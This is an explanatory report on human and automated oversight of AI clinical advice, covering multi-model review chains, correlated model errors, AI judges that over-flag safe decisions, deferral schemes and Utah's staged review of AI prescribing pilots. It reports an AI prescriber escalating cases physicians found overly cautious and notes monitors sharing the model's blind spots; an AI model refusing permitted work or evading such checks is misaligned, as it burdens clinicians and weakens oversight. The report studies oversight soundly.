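The most relevant test of one LLM reviewing another comes from the first version of NOHARM, released in December 2025. Wu and colleagues had one LLM write recommendations for each case. Other LLMs then reviewed the recommendations in turn, with instructions to reduce harm. Among the top performers, chains of three models scored 8.0 points higher on safety than single models. Chains that combined models from different companies did better than chains of models from the same company.

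The 8.0 points probably overstate what a hospital would gain by adding two reviewers to the model it already has. There are far more ways to chain three models than to use one, so comparing the best of each group favors the chains, which are more likely to include some lucky high scores. A reviewer can also add many extra tests without losing much under NOHARM's scoring. The gain was measured on written cases, so it doesn't show that patients would be safer.

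The current version of the study is more cautious. It tested self-review, in which a model revises its own answer, chains of different models, and a parallel design in which one model combines several separate answers. Teams of leading models did not always beat the best single model. The gains depended on having a strong model as the last reviewer, and a badly ordered team could do worse than one of its members alone. With the same final reviewer and the same number of models, mixed teams scored 2.6 points higher than self-review.

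Reviewing may work better than voting because a reviewer can merge answers instead of choosing between them. Most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and a reviewer can add a missing blood test without deciding that anything in the first answer was wrong. Recognising that a confident diagnosis is mistaken is harder, especially if the reviewer would have made the same one.

### Two models, one mistake

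Multiple-choice tests are the easiest way to measure how often a second model would make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second test, with 349 models and usually more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

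Models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers, which is consistent with the advantage of mixed teams in NOHARM. But more accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that picks the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects. Choosing different brands doesn't guarantee independence either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

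Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others' answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever it had made a mistake. This may be why NOHARM's teams needed a strong last reviewer, since a weak one approves errors it shares and changes good advice when it is wrong about the answer.

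A hospital needs to know whether models fail on the same cases, as well as whether they agree on the same wrong option. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting cannot correct such cases because no model gave the right answer. A reviewer that rewrites the advice could in principle find it.

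Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three models each give harmful advice in 200 of the 10,000 consultations, and each pair shares 60 of these. If all the pairs share the same 60, all three models fail together in 60 cases. If each pair shares a different 60, at least one model is right in every case. But a majority vote would do worse in the second situation, because at least two of the three models are wrong in 180 cases instead of 60.

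Even when one model has the right answer, it is hard to tell which one. Chen also gave 15 models a mixture of easier questions. The best model was right on 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Four programs then predicted which model to trust on each question, but none gained more than a small fraction of that 4.4-point difference. One was an LLM that read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths, and it picked the best overall model every time.

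Free-text advice may be worse in this respect. When the models wrote their own answers to advanced science questions instead of choosing from a list, all of them failed on the same 12.7% of the questions. A list of options helps a model find an answer it might not produce unaided, but clinicians rarely list options when they ask about a patient.

AI systems' errors also overlap in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in other research. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises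 everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

If N answers have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and a million are worth only about 1.7.

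Most of this evidence comes from outside medicine, and the exact figures won't apply to clinical advice. But it does explain why a second model can help, while a fifth or a tenth usually helps much less.

### Correcting an LLM during a hospital stay

In NOHARM, each case is a single question with a single answer. A hospital patient's care involves a series of decisions, and a correction to one affects the next. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how LLMs handle such a series by replaying 300 cases in stages. The cases were 96 admissions to a Chinese cardiology department, 96 cardiology admissions from an American hospital database, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. At each stage, the AI system received only the findings available by then. It recommended tests and treatments and advised whether the patient should stay in hospital, but nobody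 acted on its advice.

Physicians and other annotators with clinical training rated 1,372 of these decisions for the harm they could have caused. In the Chinese cases, 55.2% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76.2% for the American admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs included an unsafe decision. A reviewer that checks only the final diagnosis would miss all of these unsafe decisions.

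In the Chinese cases, the share of potentially unsafe decisions rose slightly during the stay, from 23.0% at admission to 28.0% at the intermediate stages and 29.0% at the last stage before discharge. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action (42.0%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15.0%).

Chen and colleagues then tested what happens when somebody objects. An AI judge found the first serious error in each run, and a model drafted a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason. The researchers restarted the run from the same point several times with different feedback, and physicians compared the results for 150 errors:

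| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next stage | New unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Told to reconsider, with no reason | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with clinical content | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting the decision without giving a reason barely helped, since about as many errors disappeared with no feedback at all. This matters for any design where reviewers can only approve or reject advice. The format of the correction hardly mattered, since the same content written as ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of the errors.

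But corrections also led to more new problems than bare rejections did, by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of the corrected errors ended in a safe recovery, meaning the error was gone, the next decision was at least defensible, and no new unsafe problem appeared within two stages. In another 21.4%, the model fixed the error but a new unsafe problem followed.

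Bad corrections explain only part of this. Physicians and the other annotators rated 72% of the corrections as valid and thought 9% introduced a risk of their own. Chen and colleagues suspect many corrections went out of date. For example, a correction might rightly call for treating a suspected heart attack, but the model might continue the treatment after the next day's blood tests make a heart attack unlikely. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of new problems after a correction, compared with 13% after a bare rejection. Most of the new problems were of other kinds, so outdated corrections can't be the whole explanation.

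On balance, correcting the model was still better than giving it no feedback. For every 100 errors, correction resolved about 50 more than no feedback did, but about 14 more runs developed a new unsafe problem. A reviewer that checked the model again at every stage might catch some of these new problems, but the model received feedback only once in the experiment.

### When the reviewer sounds the alarm too often

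The AI judge in this experiment, a mid-sized model called Qwen3.8-27B, knew the patient's final diagnosis, which no reviewer in a hospital would know. Even with that advantage, it rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference standard. When the judge called the potential harm severe, the physicians gave a lower rating 71% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.21 for agreement between the judge and the physicians on which decisions were unsafe, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Together, these figures are enough to work out roughly what happened in every 1,000 decisions:

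| | Physicians: unsafe | Physicians: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge: unsafe | 170 | 330 | 500 |
| AI judge: safe | 65 | 435 | 500 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The judge caught about 72% of the unsafe decisions and wrongly flagged about 43% of the safe ones. Of the 150 "first errors" it had picked out for correction, only 84 were errors by the physicians' standard.

Some of this reflects disagreement about what counts as dangerous. When ten annotators with clinical training rated the same 50 decisions, their agreement on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe was only 0.16 on a similar scale. A better model may also be less prone to overstating danger. In a sample of runs with an acceptable diagnosis, GPT-6.1 Sol found an unsafe decision in 74.5%, while the smaller judge found one in 98.0%.

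False alarms are more of a problem when errors are rare. In the invented example, where 200 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the checker is wrong in three warnings out of four. The balance changes quickly with the quality of the checker and of the advice:

| Checker and advice | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 160 | 490 | 1 in 4 |
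| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 160 | 98 | 6 in 10 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5%, but only 50 answers are harmful | 40 | 498 | 1 in 13 |
| As accurate as the AI judge above | 145 | 4,227 | 1 in 30 |

As the advice improves, the checker's warnings become less reliable, because there are fewer errors to find but about as many false alarms. If 2% of the advice is harmful, at least half of the warnings will be correct only if the checker wrongly flags no more than about 1.6% of the acceptable answers.

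If a clinician needs three minutes to deal with each warning, the 650 warnings in the first row take 32.5 hours, or about 12 minutes for each harmful answer caught. That is reasonable, and much less than the 167 hours it would take a clinician to check every answer for one minute. But this assumes the clinician takes the last warning as seriously as the first.

### What clinicians do with too many warnings

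Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem from drug alerts. Clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts start dismissing them without reading them properly, which is known as alert fatigue. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found in a review that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that each additional reminder in the same visit made American primary care clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one.

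Overriding an alert is often the right decision. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 drug alerts in American outpatient care and found that clinicians overrode just over half. Clinicians overrode 77% of the allergy alerts, and reviewers judged 92% of those overrides appropriate. They overrode alerts about patients with poor kidney function at almost the same rate, 78%, but only 12% of those overrides were judged appropriate.

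A checker that catches fewer errors can therefore prevent more harm. Suppose clinicians act on 40% of the correct warnings from the checker with 490 false alarms, which stops 64 harmful answers. A second checker catches only 60% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags just 1% of the rest, so it gives 120 correct warnings and 98 false alarms. If clinicians trust it more and act on 75% of its correct warnings, it stops 90 harmful answers. A hospital that compared the two only on how many errors they detect would choose the first checker, even though it prevents less harm.

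The hospital could avoid alert fatigue by letting the reviewer revise the advice before the clinician sees it, as in NOHARM, but each false alarm would then needlessly change good advice. If the reviewer repaired 73.6% of the 160 harmful answers it caught, as corrections did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, it would remove about 118 harmful answers. But it would revise 650 answers in total, so it would do more harm than good if over 18% of its revisions introduced a new harmful error. In the experiment, new unsafe problems followed 30.2% of corrections and 16.0% of errors that received no feedback, a difference of 14 points. The risk from a single revision of ordinary clinic advice is probably lower, because the experiment followed seriously ill patients over several days. But nobody has measured that risk in a clinic, and a clinician who sees only the revised advice couldn't tell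 which changes had made it worse.

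## Choosing which cases to check

A clinician would need 167 hours to check all 10,000 answers in the running example at one minute each. A hospital that can't spare the time, and doesn't trust an automatic checker, may review only some of the cases, to catch harmful advice before it reaches patients or to find out how often the advice is harmful.

Reviewers trying to catch errors need to see the cases most likely to contain one before anyone acts on the advice. To measure the error rate, they need a random sample, which they can review weeks later. If a hospital reviews a random 300 of the 10,000 consultations, it will find about six of the 200 harmful answers. That makes the review a very poor safeguard, but it still gives a useful, if rough, estimate of the share of advice that is harmful, about 2%.

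### What a warning signal is worth

Suppose the hospital can review 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and the reviewers catch every error they see. If it picks cases by something unrelated to error, such as the day of the week, about 2% of the reviewed cases will contain harmful advice, the same rate as in all the cases. The reviewers will then catch about 20 of the 200 harmful answers. If the hospital instead picks cases using a signal that raises the rate among reviewed cases to 8%, they will catch about 80.

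The general formula is:

errors caught = all errors × share of cases reviewed × lift × reviewers' sensitivity

The lift is the error rate among the reviewed cases divided by the average rate. If the reviewers catch only 80% of the errors they see, the 20 falls to 16 and the 80 to 64. Some AI systems do provide a good signal. The decision model JEV made about 90% of its examination errors in the least confident 31% of its answers, which is a lift of about 2.9.

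If errors are fully scattered, no feature of the case gives a lift above 1. Reviewing half the cases then catches half the errors, and the hospital has to either check every case or accept that some errors will get through.

### Even errors, uneven harm

The best reply is that harm can be concentrated even when errors are not. A wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill, while a wrong choice of skin cream usually causes a rash. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 consultations are high-stakes, and the AI is wrong in 2% of cases of both kinds:

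| | Consultations | Harmful answers | Answers that would cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Other | 9,000 | 180 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 20 |

Reviewing all the high-stakes cases catches 20 errors, no more than reviewing a random tenth of all cases would, but it prevents 10 of the 20 serious harms instead of two. Reviewers would have to read 100 high-stakes cases to prevent one serious harm, compared with 900 of the others. In *Balancing Innovation and Control*, Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) recommend guidelines that base the amount of human oversight on how badly a mistake could hurt the patient.

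The hospital has to recognise a high-stakes case before anyone knows the right answer. If it sorts cases by the AI's diagnosis or urgency rating, the mistake that produces bad advice can also keep the case out of review, as could happen with the infected heart valve. ChatGPT Health, for example, underrated the urgency of about half of true emergencies.

Sorting by the proposed treatment avoids some of this problem. Starting a steroid is risky whatever the diagnosis, so a rule requiring review of every new steroid prescription would have flagged this case. Sorting by treatment wouldn't help if the plan's only error was a missing blood culture, because there would be no dangerous treatment to sort by. To catch omissions, the hospital would have to sort by complaint instead, for instance by reviewing every case of fever that has lasted more than a week.

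### Letting the AI hand over cases

In deferral, software decides some cases itself and hands the rest to a clinician, usually the ones where its confidence is lowest. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described a well-known early system, CoDoC, in 2023. It works alongside an existing AI that scores each medical image. CoDoC uses that score to decide whether to rely on the AI's prediction or pass the image to a clinician (*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026).

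To learn when to do which, CoDoC needs the AI's score for each past case, the clinician's decision, and whether the patient had the disease. It can then compare the AI's record with the clinicians' at each level of the score. An invented example with 10,000 images shows how this can help:

| AI's score | Images | AI wrong | Clinicians wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 40 | 160 | AI |
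| Middle | 1,500 | 300 | 120 | Clinician |
| High | 500 | 25 | 50 | AI |
| Total | 10,000 | 365 | 330 | 185 wrong |

The combination makes far fewer errors than either the AI or the clinicians alone, and the clinicians read only 1,500 images. On stored images from past British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Its decisions did not affect anyone's care.

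Deferral doesn't protect patients from confident mistakes. In the table, 65 of the AI's errors have a low or high score, and no clinician sees them. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which an AI predicted from medical records whether patients had other serious illnesses. The AI registered no uncertainty for 86% of patients, so a rule based on uncertainty could defer at most 14%. Deferral raised the AI's F1 score only from 0.70 to 0.73. This score combines how many ill patients the AI finds with how often its positive results are right.

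Deferral is harder to apply to LLMs, because free text comes with no score like CoDoC's. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes a system in which an LLM hands uncertain decisions to a clinician with a written summary of the reasons for and against the diagnosis. The summary could save time, but it could also anchor the clinician to a wrong answer. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) therefore lets the software decide alone, hand over the case with the AI's suggestion, or hand it over without one. According to the same study, research on deferral usually simulates the human reader. A simulated reader may not get tired or struggle with the same cases as the AI, so a good result in simulation is weak evidence about a real clinic.

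*DoC* (2026) tests a different kind of deferral, in which the model waits for more information instead of calling a clinician. The model follows an emergency medical conversation and at each point either names a diagnosis or waits. One clinician did the same for 60 test conversations. At 30% of the way through, the model was right in 70.0% of them and the clinician in 61.7%. By the end, the clinician was right in 90.0% and the model in 80.0%. The clinician then saw the correct diagnoses and judged the model's behaviour over the conversation helpful in 35 cases and harmful in 20. These results are only a rough guide, because a single clinician both competed with the model and judged it, but they suggest that a model can be useful early in a conversation and still need a clinician to check its final diagnosis.

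### Triggers or a random share

Amoei and colleagues propose that reviewers use specific triggers to choose which cases to check, instead of checking a fixed share of all cases. Some triggers are problems in the AI's answer, such as an invented statement, a citation that doesn't support the claim, agreement with an unsafe assumption in the question, or advice that changes when someone repeats the question. Others concern the patient, such as a rare disease, unusual symptoms or an urgent condition.

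Some triggers are probably much more useful than others. Advice that changes when the question is repeated may be a weak trigger, since high-risk errors recurred almost as consistently as correct answers in the radiology test by Wind and colleagues. Rare diseases look more promising because LLMs tend to do worse on them, but someone has to suspect the rare disease first. The steroid advice might set off only the trigger for unusual symptoms. A person or program also has to screen all 10,000 answers for triggers.

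A trigger with a lift above 1 will catch more errors than a random sample of the same size. Amoei and colleagues haven't measured their trigger's lift, and they describe a prospective comparison with uniform review as the natural next study.

Even good triggers can't replace a random sample for measuring errors. Suppose the triggers select 1,000 of 10,000 cases and reviewers find 80 harmful answers in them. The other 9,000 cases might contain only 20 more, which would make the triggers excellent, or 720 more, which would make the error rate 8% in both groups and the triggers useless. The reviewers can't tell which is true from the cases they have seen.

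To find out, the hospital can review 300 of the unselected cases, chosen at random. If four of them contain harmful advice, the best estimate for all 9,000 is 120, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 300. Adding the 80 that the reviewers already found gives an estimated 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Using only the selected cases would have given 8%. Reviewers may also find kinds of error in the random sample that nobody thought to write a trigger for. Without that sample, staff who adjust the triggers would learn only from errors that the triggers already catch.

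### How many cases an audit needs

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A hospital that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A shortcut, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

| Random cases reviewed, no errors found | The error rate could still be as high as |
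|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Estimating a rate precisely takes many more cases. The number needed is 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the expected rate and d is the acceptable margin of error. To estimate a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases (3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005²). Checking them at ten minutes each would take 500 hours.

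Serious harm is rarer, so measuring it is harder still. For a serious harm that occurs in about 1% of cases, Amoei and colleagues suggest reviewing around 1,000 cases, which should include about ten examples. They say this is enough to detect the harm but not to estimate its rate precisely. With ten examples in 1,000 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

All these figures assume that the reviewers are right. If 2% of the advice is harmful, a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful answers but also flags 5% of acceptable ones would report 6.5% as harmful. An audit therefore needs a stricter standard than an everyday check, such as having a second expert confirm every reported error.

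An audit's precision depends on the number of cases reviewed and hardly at all on their share of the total. A 10% sample is 3,000 cases for a service that handles 30,000 a month, but only 20 for a clinic that handles 200. If reviewers find no errors in those 20 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

### Utah's staged reviews

Utah has written such reviews into its agreements with AI companies. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs through an AI service from Doctronic. The AI can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and it can't change the dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review. A summary by the same office describes a pilot the state has since approved,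 in which Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. In a third pilot, Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

| Pilot | Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews afterwards | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
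| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month |

In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the patient may already have taken the drug by the time a physician reviews the prescription. By the third, physicians review so few prescriptions that the sample mainly serves to measure errors. Protection then comes from the AI's escalation rules, the pharmacist, and patients who ask for a human.

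Legion's AI has to agree with physicians more than 98% of the time in the first stage and more than 99% in the second. The first stage allows four disagreements in 250, which makes it fairly easy to pass by luck. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight. The second stage allows nine disagreements in 1,000 and is much harder to pass by luck. Even an AI with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass only about one time in 200.

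The state has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves on separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. This is an improvement because the agreement's drug list has about nine classes, so 250 prescriptions spread evenly would have given each class only about 28. A class with no errors in 28 prescriptions could still have an error rate of 10%.

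Utah also considers severity when it decides what an AI may prescribe. None of the pilots covers controlled substances, and Nolla's is limited to eight topical acne medicines. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that a later renewal pilot from August AI will start with lower-risk drugs. But in Doctronic's third stage, the same 5–10% review rate applies to all renewals, from cetirizine, an allergy pill, to apixaban, a blood thinner. Reviewing more apixaban renewals and fewer cetirizine renewals would probably prevent more harm for the same work.

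### What the first Utah data show

Doctronic's early results also test deferral with real patients. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

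In every 100 cases, the AI escalated about 19 that needed a physician's attention and missed 6 or 7. The escalated 28% contained about three-quarters of the cases that needed attention, a lift of about 2.7. This is a useful signal, but if the pilot had been past its first stage, the AI would still have approved renewals in about a quarter of those cases without a physician.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed facts that the AI had failed to collect. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system can see patients' laboratory results or physicians' notes. If it can't see them, an escalation rule can't respond to a patient's kidney test results.

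Some of the 9% is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This standard is lenient because one approval outweighs one objection, but 97% would still fall short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion.

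Counting disagreements doesn't show how dangerous they are, so the pilot also rates each one for medical risk, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). About three months into the pilot, the reported ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

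Later figures are less reassuring. Nonalgorithmic, citing local reporting of state data, gives 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. If physicians reviewed about 600 renewals, the rate is about 2% (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 3.7%). Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

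A percentage sample can also reveal little about a small service. A service with fewer than 600 renewals in nine months handles at most about 67 a month, so a 10% sample would be six or seven cases a month. At that rate, reviewers would need almost four years to reach 300 cases.

### Detecting a change after an update

As with the audit of shared errors, a new version of the AI needs a new audit. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-CEO, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that once a tool is in use, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

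Routine sampling is slow to detect a change in the error rate. Suppose a hospital reviews 300 random cases a month and expects about six errors. If it investigates whenever it finds 13 or more, chance will cause a false alarm about once in ten years. But if an update doubles the error rate to 4%, the hospital has only about a 40% chance of noticing in the first month and an 80% chance within three months. If clinicians ask the AI 10,000 questions a month, about 600 additional harmful answers will reach them in those three months.

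Comparing the two versions on the same saved cases before the new one goes into use is faster. Suppose the hospital runs both on 3,000 old cases and they give materially different advice in 150. Reviewers can read just those 150, because the update made the advice neither better nor worse in the rest. If only the old version's advice is harmful in 15 of them and only the new version's is harmful in 35, the update has added a net 20 harmful errors. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 100.

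Some of the 150 differences may not come from the update, since an LLM can give different answers to the same question. Running the old version twice would help the hospital estimate how many such differences to expect. The comparison also can't reveal an error that both versions make, or how clinicians will respond to the new version.

The hospital could therefore return to full review after each major update, then reduce it in stages. Utah requires something similar in the pilots where an AI can recommend new treatment. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company has to report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

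## Which checklists carry over to machine-generated advice

Once a hospital has chosen which answers to review, the reviewers need to know what to look for. A checklist is an obvious aid, since surgical teams and nurses already rely on them. But the word covers several procedures that work quite differently, so a good result with one is weak evidence for the others.

### Four checks that are easy to confuse

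With a confirmation checklist, such as the surgical checklist, a team confirms that it has done each agreed step. A diagnostic checklist contains questions meant to make a clinician reconsider, such as what else could explain the symptoms. A forced pause makes the clinician stop before acting, or commit to an answer before seeing someone else's. In an independent double check, a second person repeats the work without seeing the first answer.

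| Check | With the infected heart valve | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation checklist | The resident confirms that the patient isn't allergic to the steroid and that the dose is right | Someone put the right step on the list |
| Diagnostic checklist | The resident answers the question "What dangerous disease could also cause this fever?" | The resident knows the disease |
| Forced pause | The software holds the steroid order until the resident has typed a diagnosis | The resident uses the pause to think |
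| Independent double check | A second doctor examines the patient without having read the AI's advice | The second doctor doesn't make the same mistake |

Of the four, only the double check brings in another person's judgement. It loses much of its value if that person already knows the first answer, a situation researchers call a primed check. Hospitals tend to use "double-checking" whether or not the second person knows the first answer. In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) proposed definitions to distinguish the different kinds of checking.

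### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in a whole province

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and London. Deaths and complications fell sharply, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of publication.

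Ontario provided a much larger test. The province announced that hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they all introduced one between 2008 and 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 109,000 operations before the change with 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals:

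| | Before the checklist | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight WHO hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight WHO hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The odds ratio for death in Ontario was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The checklist may therefore have prevented up to a fifth of deaths, or none, but it almost certainly didn't halve them. About 60% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, which few patients die from. That can't explain the whole difference, because deaths didn't fall significantly among emergency patients either.

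Perhaps many teams did not really use the list. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010, but the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients with a complete list but did not fall among those with a partial one. Much of that difference probably doesn't reflect the checklist's effect, since a team is most likely to skip the form when a patient is already close to death.

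The other possibility is that the 2009 study overstated the effect. It compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. A hospital can also improve by chance and publish the result as a success for its checklist. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three, when chance alone would produce two or three of each.

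Later studies had mixed results. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments started using the list in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths could have been due to chance. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found that complications after surgery didn't consistently decrease. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the WHO study, the studies with large effects either combined the list with extensive team training or used a much longer list covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario required no formal team training. The checklist can probably prevent harm, but requiring everyone to fill it in doesn't seem to be enough.

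### Questions and pauses for diagnosis

A surgical team can see whether the correct side of the body is marked. Diagnostic checklists include questions such as "What else could this be?", which can't be answered by ticking a box, and much less evidence supports these checklists than surgical ones.

Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, suggest several such questions for intensive care. A doctor might ask which diagnosis would be dangerous to miss, which finding contradicts the leading explanation, and whether a treatment could be hiding the real problem. They also recommend a short pause at risky moments, such as when a patient suddenly gets worse or moves to another team, but note that no controlled trial has yet shown that such pauses improve diagnosis.

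Cognitive forcing, a related method, has people use a deliberate thinking strategy to counter their biases. In at least one trial, by Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2014), it didn't reduce diagnostic errors among medical students, as Amoei and colleagues note. Students may be a poor test, because a prompt to consider other diseases does little to help someone who doesn't know them.

Two other experiments are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Juliane Kämmer and colleagues (2021) gave medical students lists of possible diagnoses, which helped when the right diagnosis was on the list but not when it was missing. John Ely and Mark Graber (2015) had some practising doctors read a list of possible diagnoses aloud to their patients. These doctors made errors in 11.2% of cases and the others in 17.8%, but the study had only 14 doctors and 100 patients, so the difference could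 easily be due to chance.

Forced pauses have a somewhat better record when the first answer comes from an AI system. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises earlier experiments in which people had to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's. This reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in tasks with a single decision. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three kinds of forced pause failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Those participants may be the most likely to need a pause.

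### Two nurses and one dose

The closest existing parallel to reviewing AI advice is a nurse checking a dose that another nurse has prepared. Many hospitals do this routinely, but *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found only 13 studies with usable figures and rated three of them as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule to double-check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

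One of the good studies was a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), who planted two errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. Among nurses giving a drug that required a double check, 33% noticed a wrong dose and all noticed a wrong drug. Among those giving a drug that required only one nurse's check, 9% noticed the wrong dose and 54% noticed the wrong drug. The two groups handled different drugs, which may explain part of the gap. The nurses also found both errors more often when the second nurse worked independently.

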